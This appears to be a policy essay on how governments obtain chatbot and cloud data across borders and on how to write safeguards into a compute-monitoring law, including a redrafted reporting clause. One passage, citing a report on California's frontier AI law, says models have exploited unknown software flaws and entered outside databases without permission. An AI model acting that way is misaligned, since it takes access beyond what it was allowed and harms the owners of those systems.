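Chatbot conversations are harder to keep private from the company than messages are, because the model needs readable text. A messaging company only has to carry messages, so it can leave them encrypted from one phone to the other. One solution for chatbots is to run the model on the user's own device. Another is to run it in a sealed part of a server that the company's staff can't inspect. The user's phone checks a signed record of the software running there, then encrypts the prompt so that only the sealed part can decrypt it. Apple has offered a service like this since 2024. The protection depends on the hardware, and researchers with physical access to the machine have broken some sealed systems.

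Police would lose a source of evidence, and the company would find it harder to spot users planning violence. But investigators could still get account and payment records from the company, and with a warrant they could get chats from a suspect's phone, much as the FBI got Heppner's documents. They would mainly lose the ability to search millions of users' chats to find who asked a particular question. That would be a real loss for the detectives with the broken cameras, but the protection is meant for people like the 2,999 others on their list.

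## When a foreign government asks for cloud records

American detectives can take an American company to an American court, but cloud services often involve more than one country. A company based in California may keep a French customer's chats on a server in Ireland, so three governments have some claim to the chats. One may order the company to hand over data that another forbids it to release.

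### Asking the other government first

The traditional route is mutual legal assistance. Police send a request through their own justice ministry to the other country's, and a court there orders the provider to comply under that country's law. If foreign police want the contents of an account with a US provider, a US judge has to find probable cause, even if the law in the police's own country requires less.

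This can take months, as Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) notes, while someone can delete a file in moments. But the second government can refuse to help with a political prosecution, and the newer routes gain speed by giving up much of that protection.

### The CLOUD Act

In 2013 American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails it stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and an appeals court agreed with it in 2016. In March 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider under US jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it keeps that data. Prosecutors still need a warrant for content.

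The act also lets some foreign governments skip mutual legal assistance. US law normally bars an American provider from giving them the contents of communications, but an agreement with Washington can lift that bar. Britain's took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. Orders under these agreements must concern serious crime, identify a specific person or account, and be open to review by a judge or other independent authority. They can't target Americans or infringe freedom of speech.

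American officials don't check individual orders, so the United States assesses a country's legal system in advance and leaves the provider to spot a bad request. In the first two years of the agreement between Britain and the United States, Britain sent American providers more than 20,000 orders, nearly all for live interception, and the United States sent British providers 63.

### European production orders

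Since 18 August 2026, the E-Evidence Regulation has let authorities in one EU country order a provider in another to hand over data within 10 days, or within eight hours in an emergency. It applies everywhere in the EU except Denmark and covers data wherever the provider stores it, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Seven days out, the EU’s e-evidence regime goes live Aug. 18*. An American company that serves EU customers has to name an office or representative in the EU to receive orders. The regulation clearly covers cloud hosts and probably covers chatbots that store users' conversations.

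A prosecutor can order a provider to name an account holder without a judge's approval, according to EUR-Lex's *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings*. An order for the contents of chats needs approval from a judge or court, and the offence must usually carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. That threshold is low enough to include publicly insulting Poland's president, which the country's criminal code has long punished with up to three years in prison.

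When an order seeks content, the provider's country normally gets a copy and has 10 days to refuse. It can do so to protect press freedom, to prevent a manifest breach of a fundamental right, or, for many offences, because the conduct isn't a crime there. But the regulation, as adopted by the Council of the European Union, drops this step if the offence probably took place in the ordering country and the person whose data is sought lives there. A government pursuing a critic at home will nearly always meet both conditions.

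The company can object, but the certificate it receives leaves out the summary of the case and the reasons the order is necessary. If the company refuses, the ordering state has to ask the company's country to enforce the order, and that country can decline on press-freedom or fundamental-rights grounds. Refusing also exposes the company to a fine of up to 2 percent of its worldwide turnover, while a company that complies in good faith is protected from liability to its users.

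Supporters can fairly point out that electronic evidence matters in an estimated 85 percent of EU criminal investigations, most of which have nothing to do with politics. But Ireland's justice minister expects providers there to receive hundreds of thousands of orders a year, according to ComplexDiscovery, and that volume could make careful checking difficult.

### British capability notices

A British technical capability notice requires a company to keep the ability to supply data later. It doesn't authorise access to any particular account, according to CADE's *Apple challenges UK order on access to encrypted iCloud data*; that requires a separate warrant. The Home Secretary issues the notice, and a senior judge must approve it. The company is not allowed to reveal that the notice exists, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, so customers usually learn of one only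 through a leak.

Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps encryption keys on users' devices, so Apple can't read their iCloud files even under a valid order, as The Record explains. In January 2025, Britain's Home Office reportedly ordered Apple to preserve access to iCloud data. Computer Weekly reported that a tribunal document, based on "assumed facts", described a demand covering all iCloud data of users worldwide, not only the files under the stronger encryption. Apple withdrew the feature from Britain that February instead of building a way to access the encrypted files.

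The US government announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Later that year the Home Office issued another notice, which people familiar with it believe covers only British customers. Apple challenged the new notice in July 2026, according to CyberInsider's *Apple challenges new UK demand to access encrypted iCloud data*.

Limiting the notice to British users helps, because a dissident in Cairo can then keep encrypted backups. EFF's claim that the limit "doesn't make it any better" is therefore too strong. But the same power could probably stop a chatbot company from moving British users' chats to servers that its staff can't read. The public might never find out, because the company could just not launch the feature.

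### Chinese security laws

Article 35 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 makes companies cooperate when police or state security agencies need data for a criminal or national security investigation. It calls for strict approval procedures but doesn't require a judge's approval. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 adds a general duty to support intelligence work and keep it secret. Neither article requires anyone to tell the customer.

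Article 36 of the Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without official permission. Without that permission, a Chinese provider can't legally comply with a foreign order for its records, though Chinese authorities can compel it to hand them over.

Chinese officials deny that they make companies hand over data held abroad in breach of local law. It is unclear whether China's intelligence law applies to a Chinese company's servers in Frankfurt, and the company would struggle to get a reliable answer because China lacks independent courts. The law more clearly covers DeepSeek's own chatbot, which stored users' data in China according to its 2025 privacy policy. Someone who runs DeepSeek's open-weight model on a computer outside China doesn't send the company any data.

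### Section 702 and data centres

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad through companies in the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), a special court approves the procedures for up to a year at a time but doesn't review each target. The agencies don't have to suspect a target of a crime, because "foreign intelligence" includes information about the conduct of US foreign affairs. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

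Only an "electronic communication service provider" has to help. Until 2024 the term covered phone companies, email and cloud services, and other communication providers with access to messages. The surveillance court reportedly ruled that a data centre for cloud computing didn't qualify. Congress responded in April 2024 by extending the term to any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. Congress exempted hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants, but not data centres or office landlords.

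A chatbot company may keep its own servers in a building that another firm runs. The government could probably demand records from the chatbot company before 2024, but that company has a reputation with its users to protect. Since 2024 the government can apparently go to the building's operator instead, which has access to the machines but no relationship with the users and little reason to contest the demand. Encryption would limit what the operator could hand over.

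Defenders called the change "exceedingly narrow" because it answered one court ruling. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for limits on surveillance, replied that officials had deliberately used broad wording to hide which kind of provider they meant. The critics have the better argument about the text, since a later administration can apply the wording in full, whatever the first one intended. Mark Warner, then chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, promised to narrow the definition, but in June 2026 a bill to do so was still pending.

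Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported that House Republican leaders failed to pass a five-year renewal, then an 18-month renewal that President Trump had demanded. Congress extended the law to 30 April and then to 12 June, when it lapsed after another failed House vote.

Collection continued after Section 702 lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court approvals and orders to providers stay in force until they expire, along with the providers' protection from lawsuits. The current approval runs to 17 March 2027, nine months after the lapse. Drafters who rely on an expiry date should check which powers and protections continue after it.

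In November, intelligence chiefs asked Congress to restore the law. The government has said that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Senator Ron Wyden and other critics want a warrant requirement first. The requirement would apply to searches for Americans' communications, so it would not protect a foreign customer.

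| Route | Who gives the order | Is a judge involved? | Is the customer told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance to the US | A US court, at a foreign government's request | Yes, for content | Often by the provider, unless a court forbids it |
| CLOUD Act, US warrant | A US court | Yes | The same |
| CLOUD Act agreement | The foreign authority | A judge or other independent authority can review it | Depends on that country's law |
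| EU production order | A judge, or a prosecutor for names | Yes, for content | By the authority, which may delay or omit it |
| UK capability notice | The Home Secretary | Yes, to approve the notice | No |
| Chinese security laws | Police and security agencies | No | No duty to tell |
| Section 702 | The US government | For yearly procedures, not each target | Generally no |

### A dissident's chats

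In a hypothetical case, a blogger in country A drafts articles with an American company's chatbot, which runs on servers in country B. Police in country A accuse her of insulting the state and want the chats and the account holder's name.

If A is outside the EU and has no CLOUD Act agreement, its police can start by emailing the company. The Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider may voluntarily give American officials, but allows it to give a foreign government a customer's name and internet address. The company's own policy is therefore the blogger's main protection against being identified.

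The chats are harder to get. The act bars the company from handing them over, so the police need mutual legal assistance. The US Justice Department should refuse, because insulting the state isn't a crime in America. A request that described her as a tax evader or a funder of terrorism, with enough evidence to convince a judge, might succeed. If the police asked B instead, the request would go to the data-centre operator, which may hold only encrypted files.

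The police may also have ways around the law. If the company has staff in A, officers can threaten to arrest them. Brazilian police detained a Facebook executive in 2016 because WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, had not produced messages in a drug case. If the police in A already know who the blogger is, they can seize her phone and read her chat history in the app.

The answer changes if A and B are both in the EU. A prosecutor could get her name within 10 days. A judge could order the company to hand over her chats if the offence carried a long enough sentence, and B's authorities would not get a copy of the order because she lives in A. The company could object that American law forbids the disclosure, which would suspend the order while a court in A decided whether to uphold it.

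If A had a CLOUD Act agreement, it could send its order for the chats directly to the company. An order over an insult should fail the agreement's tests on serious crime and free speech, provided someone at the company recognises what the case is about.

### What a sovereign cloud prevents

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, about data that French public bodies entrust to the company. It asked whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass this data to the US government without French consent. Carniaux said he could not, but added that this had never happened. His answer follows from the CLOUD Act, which applies to data an American company controls whether it is stored in Paris or Virginia, and is not evidence of secret transfers.

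Cloud companies now sell "sovereign" services to customers who worry about this. Amazon opened a European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026, with a separate European company and local staff. Microsoft and Google license technology to French-controlled operators, Bleu and S3NS. France's SecNumCloud security label limits how much of a provider non-European shareholders may own.

Amazon's version still has an American parent company, so how well it protects data depends on whether that parent can still obtain it. A French-controlled operator is much harder for an American court to reach, though a European company with a large US business may come under US jurisdiction. The French-controlled operator also still needs software updates from its American supplier, and Washington could order the supplier to stop providing them, as it did with two AI models in June.

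Local hosting offers less protection against spies. Section 702 surveillance works through companies subject to American law, but the National Security Agency can also collect foreigners' communications abroad under a presidential order, without court approval. Moving data out of the United States may even remove a layer of review.

Local hosting also makes data easier for the local police to obtain. A French hospital that moves its records to a French-owned provider gains protection from American orders and loses little, because it already answers to French courts. For the blogger in A, a server in their own country is the worst choice. Since 2015, Russia has required companies to store Russian citizens' personal data inside the country, so those citizens don't get to choose where it is kept.

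### Choices for a reviewer

If only the customer holds the encryption keys, the server's location can matter much less, because the provider can hand over only scrambled files. This works well for backups and archives but less well for chatbot conversations. Reviewers should ask whether the provider can restore a lost key, because a provider that can do so can also decrypt the files for the police.

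Under the EU regulation, an order normally goes to the organisation that decides how the data is used, not to its cloud host. A newspaper that rents servers should therefore hear about an order for its files and have a chance to object. But investigators can go straight to the host if approaching the newspaper might harm the case, and can ask the host not to tell the newspaper. Public bodies have stronger protection, because only authorities in their own country can order data from their host. A drafter could extend that rule to news organisations and civil-society groups.

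Laws that require foreign providers to open a local office deserve similar care. The office gives customers someone to sue, but the police can also arrest its staff. A safer compromise is to require a representative who can accept legal papers but has no access to customer data.

A provider cannot give any government a record it never collected. In October 2026 the messaging service Signal answered an American grand jury subpoena with the only data it had, which was when the account was created and the date it last connected. Investigators of serious crimes get no more than that either. Anyone drafting a rule that makes providers keep login histories should consider which other governments could ask for them. The cloud rule that the US proposed in 2024 would have made providers store foreign customers' internet addresses to help American investigators, and a prosecutor in Warsaw could have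 ordered them to hand over the same logs.

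## Writing legal limits into a monitoring law

Legislators will sometimes decide that the government needs a record of who rents very large amounts of computing power. Keeping no record is safest, but if they require one, they can still restrict how officials use it. Those limits belong in the law that requires the record, because the next government can drop a promise made in guidance or a press release.

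### Eleven limits and how each one fails

The table follows a record from its collection to its possible misuse.

| Limit | What the clause would provide | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of purposes | Officials may use the records only for the purposes listed here, and no other law permits any other use | A later law adds a purpose, or officials stretch a listed one |
| Threshold in statute | The duty starts at a stated amount of computing, which only the legislature may lower | Computing gets cheaper until ordinary customers exceed the number |
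| Verify and delete | The provider checks the fact it needs, notes the result and destroys the evidence by a set date | A contractor keeps copies, or a court suspends deletion |
| Separate custody | A body that cannot investigate or punish anyone holds the records | Enforcement agencies download the whole database |
| Court order for access | A judge must find specific facts about one named or numbered customer | The judge hears only the government and approves nearly everything |
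| No general power to disable | Officials may stop a chip, account or model only for a danger defined in this law | They use export law instead, or lean on the company by telephone |
| Notice, reasons and fast appeal | The customer gets written reasons within a day and a hearing within three | A secrecy exception covers most cases, or the order ends before the hearing |
| Published criteria and decisions | Officials may not refuse anyone under an unpublished test | The published test is too vague to check |
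| Access log and independent audit | The system records who opened which record and why, and an outsider reads the log | The auditor loses members, money or access |
| Expiry date | The power ends on a set date, along with every order made under it | Renewal becomes routine, or old orders stay in force |
| Remedies | Victims can claim a fixed sum, and no tribunal may use unlawfully obtained evidence | Victims never find out |

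Drafters can easily leave out the ban on uses that other laws permit. In 1961 the US Supreme Court let a regulator demand a paper company's own copies of its confidential census forms, because the census law protected only the copies held by the government. Congress made companies' copies immune from legal process the following year. A compute law without similar wording would let police use an ordinary subpoena to get reports that the law barred them from seeing.

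### How Congress ended bulk collection of phone records

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act let the FBI ask a secret surveillance court for orders to obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. From 2006, officials persuaded the court that nearly every American's call records were relevant, since a terrorist's calls might be among them. More than a dozen judges approved the programme. The public learned of it in June 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked one of the orders.

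The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in January 2014 finding no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. The section was due to expire on 1 June, which forced Congress to act. The USA FREEDOM Act, signed on 2 June, required officials to name a particular person, account, address or device when seeking records, and left the records with the phone companies. Bulk collection stopped that November.

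The replacement still allowed officials to collect the records of a target's contacts and of those people's contacts. In 2017 the National Security Agency (NSA) received more than 534 million call records, including duplicates, from orders covering 40 targets. It later found that companies had sent it records it had no right to hold. The NSA deleted everything the programme had collected since 2015 and abandoned it. A rule that officials must start from one suspect therefore also needs to limit how far beyond that suspect they can collect records.

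Enforcing the limit took nine years, a leak, a court ruling and an expiry date. Requiring a court order achieved little while the judges interpreted one word very broadly.

### Census records in wartime

American census law promised confidentiality before the Second World War. The Census Bureau still gave the army counts of Japanese Americans by city block, which helped the army plan their removal from the West Coast. The counts contained no names, so the bureau could say it had kept its promise. In March 1942 Congress suspended the promise for the rest of the war. Historians Margo Anderson and William Seltzer later found that in 1943 the bureau gave the Secret Service details of 79 people of Japanese ancestry around Washington.

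Congress restored confidentiality in 1947, but no clause in the pre-war law could have stopped a later Congress from suspending it. Only destroying the names after counting them would have protected those 79 people, and the block counts would still have been dangerous. Similarly, a compute registry that publishes usage by data centre can expose a tenant's usage if it is the only large tenant in the building.

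### Tax records and immigration enforcement

Congress restricted the sharing of tax records in 1976, after the Watergate scandal revealed that the executive branch had used them to harass its enemies. When an agency wants records for a criminal case unrelated to tax, it must give the Internal Revenue Service the taxpayer's name and address. Only staff who are "personally and directly engaged" in the case may then receive the records.

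In April 2025 the Treasury and Homeland Security secretaries agreed to share taxpayers' addresses for immigration enforcement. The acting IRS commissioner resigned in protest (Bramwell 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) then asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people.

The IRS gave ICE 47,289 addresses. *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, reports that for nine in ten of them the IRS matched a name and taxpayer number without comparing the address ICE had provided. The IRS accepted any address field that contained a five- or nine-digit number, and some entries read "Unknown Address". *D.C. Circuit Sides with CHC and 115 Members of Congress* (2026), a Congressional Hispanic Caucus statement from lawmakers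 who filed a brief against the IRS, says ICE named the same employee as the contact for all 1.28 million requests.

In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to block the IRS's agreement to share taxpayer data with ICE. The statute protects a taxpayer's identity, including the address, less than the contents of a return, so the IRS may release it on a proper request. The judges found nothing in the text against requesting addresses alone or on a huge scale. On 8 September, however, the court unanimously upheld a block on the procedure the IRS had used under the agreement, because that procedure neither required a real address nor limited the data to staff working on the case. The IRS must now notify the trial court before it shares more data, a condition the judges called a reasonable balance, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer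 data with ICE* (2026).

The trial judge found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times, as Fortune's *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE approximately 42,695 times* (2026) reported. That figure counts the addresses the IRS released without the required check. The IRS itself estimated that ICE had supplied an incomplete or insufficient address for fewer than 5 percent of the people whose addresses ICE received, or at most about 2,400.

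A judge in Massachusetts went further in February and barred ICE from using the addresses it already had. The government has appealed, arguing that the law allows the sharing and that the challengers have no right to sue (Shaw (2026), in *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*). The appeals court was due to hear arguments on 7 October.

Limiting disclosure to criminal investigations did little to stop the transfer, because ICE could say that it was investigating crimes. The requirements that helped were a real address and a named investigator, which an outsider could check. But the IRS had already handed over the addresses when the first judge acted in November 2025. The statute also gave names and addresses weaker protection than income figures, although someone hiding from the government has most to fear from disclosure of their address. A compute law should protect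 a customer's name at least as strongly as the amount of computing they use.

### When the auditor disappears

The watchdog that criticised the phone programme normally has five members and needs three to conduct official business. In early 2025 President Trump removed two of its Democratic members, and the chair was already due to leave. That left one member, Beth Williams, a Republican. According to The Record, the board could no longer open or close projects, though staff could continue approved work.

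A federal judge ruled the removals illegal, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended the members' reinstatement that July. It rejected their argument that the public would suffer if the board could not function. In April 2026 the board's staff published a report praising Section 702, the foreign surveillance law, and warning that the FBI might miss threats by searching for Americans' information too rarely. In Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), critics said this was not a real board report. The board replied that it had followed rules adopted in October 2024, when it still had a quorum. That answers the procedural complaint, but one member cannot provide the disagreement that a bipartisan board is meant to produce.

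Congress now has fewer ways to protect an auditor from being fired. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress may not stop the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The ruling probably extends to other commissions that make binding rules, decide cases or sue in the government's name. It might not cover a board that only investigates and reports, but drafters cannot rely on this because the Court did not define executive power.

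The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could instead require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. Those rules restrain an agency that can punish people, but a quorum rule for a watchdog would let the president stop it from acting by firing enough members to break the quorum.

A monitoring law could reverse that incentive by suspending officials' access to the records whenever the auditor lacks a quorum for more than 90 days. A president who emptied the board would then lose access to the data. But senators could shut down monitoring by refusing to confirm new members. Congress could instead give the audit to the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress and whose head the president cannot fire. The office can expose misuse but has no power to stop it.

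### Making expiry dates and remedies work

Section 702 collection can continue for nine months after the law's June lapse because Congress had written in a "safety net", Kia Hamadanchy of the ACLU told States Newsroom (2026). Some transition is sensible, since a sudden stop could ruin a live investigation, but 30 days would give officials time to seek individual warrants, which remain available under the older part of the surveillance law (Cato Institute, 2026).

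Courts are often reluctant to grant remedies that a statute does not provide. In *United States v. Moalin* (2020), an appeals court found that the bulk phone programme had broken the surveillance law but let the defendants' convictions stand. That part of the law did not provide for excluding evidence, and the judges thought the phone records had not tainted the evidence used at trial. Since 1984, the Supreme Court has generally allowed unlawfully obtained evidence in deportation hearings. A clause that excludes evidence only from criminal trials would therefore have done little to protect the people whose addresses went to ICE.

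Claims for money can fail because the law does not cover the harm. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a pilot could not recover damages for mental distress under the Privacy Act after one federal agency told another about his HIV status. Tax law instead sets minimum damages of $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure, so 42,695 disclosures would come to nearly $43 million. But the government does not have to pay if the official misread the law in good faith. Drafters could let that excuse protect the official from personal punishment and still have the government compensate the victim.

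### First Amendment safeguards for licensing models

A government that licenses a model's weights decides in advance who may publish them. If weights are speech, this is a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but that restricting their open release would still be a prior restraint. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the amendment protects what models produce, because Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source and companies make editorial choices when they train a model. Weights are hard to treat only as speech because they also work like machinery, and the same file that writes a sonnet can be used to hack a bank.

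*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, however courts answer that question. The best-known protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A cinema owner was convicted of showing a film without submitting it to the state's censors, although Maryland admitted that it would have approved the film. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the censors could delay a film for months while its owner fought them in court.

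Adapted to model weights, the protections would work like this:

1. The law sets a narrow and objective test, such as a score on a named test of hacking ability, instead of "a threat to national security".
2. Officials have a short deadline, and the developer may release the model if they miss it.
3. To block a release for longer, the government has to go to court and prove the danger. The developer does not have to prove that the model is safe.
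4. The judge has to decide quickly, and the block stays in place only until then.

Courts may not insist on all of this. In later cases about licences for adult businesses, the Supreme Court accepted ordinary court review where the licensing criteria did not depend on what the business wanted to say. Courts might treat a test of hacking ability the same way, which is a good reason to write the protections into the statute now. The order of June 2026 would have failed at the first step, and the review framework that followed might too. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders cannot tell which models the framework covers.

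The main objection is practical, because judges are not experts in hacking and people might learn from the proof how to misuse the model. A closed hearing with a court-appointed expert would help with both problems, though it would give the public less to check.

Free-speech law may also restrict reporting duties. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that state laws requiring AI companies to disclose information could be unconstitutional. The closest precedent for a duty to name customers is *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required tens of thousands of charities to report their major donors' names every year but hardly used the names to start investigations. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because the state could have asked for the names when it needed them. A compute law that collected advocacy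 groups' names in advance would invite the same challenge, but one that covered only a few giant customers would be much easier to defend.

### State "right to compute" laws

Montana passed the first state "right to compute" law in 2025. The state and local governments may restrict people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The definition of computing resources is broad enough to cover a laptop, a rented server or an AI model. The law counts preventing fraud and dealing with nuisances from data centres among the compelling interests. Legislators elsewhere have introduced similar bills, and some in New Hampshire have proposed a constitutional amendment.

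The Montana law would give a resident a strong argument against a state rule requiring a licence to run a model at home, but it would do much less against monitoring. A duty to report large customers does not obviously restrict anyone's ability to compute, so a court might never apply the demanding test. State law also cannot block a valid federal measure, and nearly all the American chip and model controls of 2026 were federal. Drafters who want to stop surveillance as well as bans would need to name compulsory identification and reporting in the text.

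### Can law restrain a government that wants to abuse its power?

Some critics argue that the only reliable protection is never to collect the data. Their strongest example is the Netherlands, where efficient population registers recorded people's religion before the war. The German occupiers used them to find Jews, and about three-quarters of Dutch Jews were murdered, compared with about 40 percent in Belgium. Historians also give other reasons for the difference, but a privacy clause in Dutch law could not have bound the occupiers. An elected legislature can also remove a limit, as the census case shows.

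Defenders of legal limits can point to the tax case. An administration determined to use the records got about 47,000 of the 1.28 million addresses it wanted, lost its acting commissioner, admitted its errors under oath and is now under a court's supervision. The number was low partly because few names matched, not only because of the law. But without the 1976 conditions, the challengers would have had little to enforce. Limits like these work best when officials still obey judges and worry about prosecution, as they do in most governments that misuse data.

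Doing without monitoring is risky too. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on California's frontier AI law, notes that models have exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. It says that acting early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed. It proposes that companies disclose evidence about their models and that public bodies verify it, which requires far less information about individual users than a customer register does.

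Governments can also control AI without a monitoring law. In June 2026 the US government used export powers written for other purposes to cut off two models. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that officials' power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers protected expression. A narrow statute that explicitly replaced those improvised powers could leave the government with less discretion than it has now.

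The critics are right about records that link names to conversations or political activity, because the harm would be severe and nobody can recall a copied database. Their argument is much weaker for a count of chips in a data centre, because a hostile government could get that count by sending an inspector.

### Redrafting a reporting duty

Suppose a legislature is considering this clause, invented for the purpose:

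> A provider of computing services must report to the Interior Ministry any customer whose use of computing is large or may threaten public security. The report must identify the customer and include any information the ministry requests. The ministry may share reports with other authorities and may direct a provider to suspend a customer.

A newspaper rents 20 AI chips for three months to search a leak of government documents. The minister could abuse the clause in at least three ways:

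- **Identify the newspaper.** The ministry issues guidance that "large" means more than ten chips, and the provider reports the newspaper by name.
- **Punish it through another agency.** The ministry sends the report to the tax authority, which audits the newspaper's owner.
- **Silence it.** A week before publication, the ministry orders the provider to suspend the account.

To repair the law, the legislature has to write a threshold into the act itself, because a number set by the minister would change nothing. It also has to delete the phrase "or may threaten public security", which would let officials ignore the threshold. A suitable threshold might be 7 million H100-hours in any 90 days. One H100-hour is an hour on Nvidia's H100 chip or equal processing power on another chip. Providers can calculate usage from their bills without opening anyone's files. At $2 an hour, 7 million H100-hours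 cost about $14 million, and at 40 percent utilisation they amount to about 10²⁵ operations. The newspaper would use 43,200 H100-hours, less than 1 percent of the threshold.

Limiting the use of reports to "national security" would not stop the tax audit either, because the minister could describe the leak as a security matter. The redraft therefore lists specific breaches and keeps names out of the reports. It also drops the power to suspend customers:

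> 1. A provider must report each customer who uses more than 7 million H100-hours in any 90 days. Only the legislature may lower this number.
> 2. The report goes to the national measurement institute. It gives the amount of computing, the dates, the data centre and a random reference number, but not the customer's name, which the provider keeps.
> 3. Officials may use reports only to find work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or breaches of chip export licences. No other law permits any other use, and no court or tribunal may admit evidence obtained in breach of this act.
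> 4. A judge may order the provider to reveal a name if specific facts suggest such a breach. The provider must tell the customer at once, or within 60 days if the judge finds that earlier notice would ruin the investigation.
> 5. This act gives nobody the power to suspend a customer. A provider must record any official request to do so and send the customer a copy within a day.
> 6. The institute must log every use of the reports. The national audit office must publish a yearly review, and officials lose access to the reports if it is more than 90 days late.
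> 7. The institute must delete each report after two years. This act and every order under it expire after four years. Anyone whose name officials obtain unlawfully may claim a fixed sum.

This act no longer allows the first two abuses, because the newspaper is far below the threshold and the tax authority cannot lawfully use the reports. Police could still seek the provider's ordinary billing records under other laws, as they could before.

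The minister might also call the provider and hint that its government contracts are at risk. No reporting law can prevent that call, but the fifth clause would expose it if the provider obeys. In the United States the newspaper could then sue, since the Supreme Court held unanimously in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce companies into punishing a group for its views. An official could also lie to a judge to get a customer's name. The customer would learn of the order within 60 days and could challenge the evidence.

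The redraft gives up a good deal of security. A training run like the one for DeepSeek's V3 model, which took about 2.8 million chip-hours, would fall below the reporting threshold. A developer with a larger project could split it between three providers and stay below the threshold at each. Officials would need a judge's approval to learn a customer's name, and by then a short run might be over. Some customers would destroy evidence after getting notice, and a guilty customer might escape punishment because an official broke the rules.

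The redraft would also not help enforce the American rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies. That rule starts at roughly 760 H100s, which would use only about 1.6 million hours in 90 days. A government that wanted to enforce it would need a much lower threshold, and should apply that threshold only to customers based in the listed countries.
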